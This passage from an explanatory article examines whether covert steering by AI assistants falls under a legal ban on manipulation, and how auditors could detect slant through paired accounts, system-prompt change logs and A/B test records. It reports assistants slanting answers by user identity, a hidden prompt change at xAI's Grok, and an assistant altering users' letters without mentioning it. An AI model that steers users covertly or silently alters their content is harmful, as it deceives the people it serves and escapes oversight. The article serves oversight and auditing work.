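Because the ban covers "aim or effect", a regulator doesn't have to prove that the company meant to distort anyone's decision, which is one of the hardest parts of a covert steering claim. But the technique must still be of a prohibited kind. An accidental slant from training data would be hard to describe as purposefully manipulative, so most latent persuasion probably falls outside the ban.

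The requirement of significant harm excludes much of the rest. Steering a shopper to one $7 novel instead of another would not qualify, but talking someone into a ruinous pension while hiding a bank's interest might. It is unclear whether a small shift in many people's political opinions counts as significant harm, even if it could decide a referendum. The Act's preamble adds that common and legitimate commercial practices, such as lawful advertising, are not harmful manipulation in themselves.

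### Why outsiders rarely see intent

The table sorts the main cases by the four requirements:

| Case | Slanted? | Intended? | Hidden from users? | Moved users? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political leanings found in audits | Yes, often depending on the user | Not shown, except where a developer has stated a political aim | Users can't see what others are told | Not measured for these leanings |
| Grok's prompt, February and May 2025 | Yes | Yes, by someone at xAI | Yes, until users exposed it | Not measured |
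| Labelled advertisements in ChatGPT | Not in the answers, according to OpenAI | Yes, for the advertisements | No | Not shown |
| Letters changed by the assistant | Yes, in simulations | No evidence that anyone intended it | Sometimes, if the model doesn't mention it | Yes, in an imaginary task with a scripted assistant |

No row has evidence for all four. Intent is the hardest column to fill, because an accident of training and a paid instruction could put the same sentences on Ana's screen. Timoneda adds that developers disclose only part of what shapes an answer, so an outsider usually can't tell which step produced it.

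Outsiders can at least measure a slant more precisely by setting up pairs of accounts that differ in one respect, such as the user's stated politics or city, and asking the same questions from both. Large differences show up quickly, but mild ones take many conversations to detect. Auditors would need about 390 conversations with each assistant to have an 80% chance of distinguishing one that favours the closure in 60% of its answers from one that favours it in 50%. Timoneda had 50 for each combination of model, topic and identity, which was enough to find the striking differences he reports, but a sample of that size could miss a 10-point difference.

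Finding the cause requires access to the company's records. The most useful one would be a dated history of every change to the system prompt, showing who asked for each one and why. An auditor who could also run the model with and without each change would learn how it affected the answers. For slants that come from training, the equivalent records are the company's guidelines for the people or models that rate answers. For advertising, auditors would need the contracts, and logs showing whether the assistant had finished its answer before the software selected a sponsor.

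Records of a company's own experiments could be even more revealing. Companies routinely test two versions of a product against each other. If a company tested two wordings of a recommendation and kept the one that led to more sales of a partner's goods, the records would be evidence of both intent and effect. Auditors wouldn't need to read private conversations for any of this, because they can collect the assistant's answers with scripted users and ask the company for totals on sales or opinions.

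Change records are less useful against an insider who wants to hide something, because someone who slants a prompt to protect the company's owner is unlikely to record that reason. After the incidents of February and May 2025, the public had to rely on xAI's statement that the changes were unauthorised, because nobody outside the company could check who had approved them.
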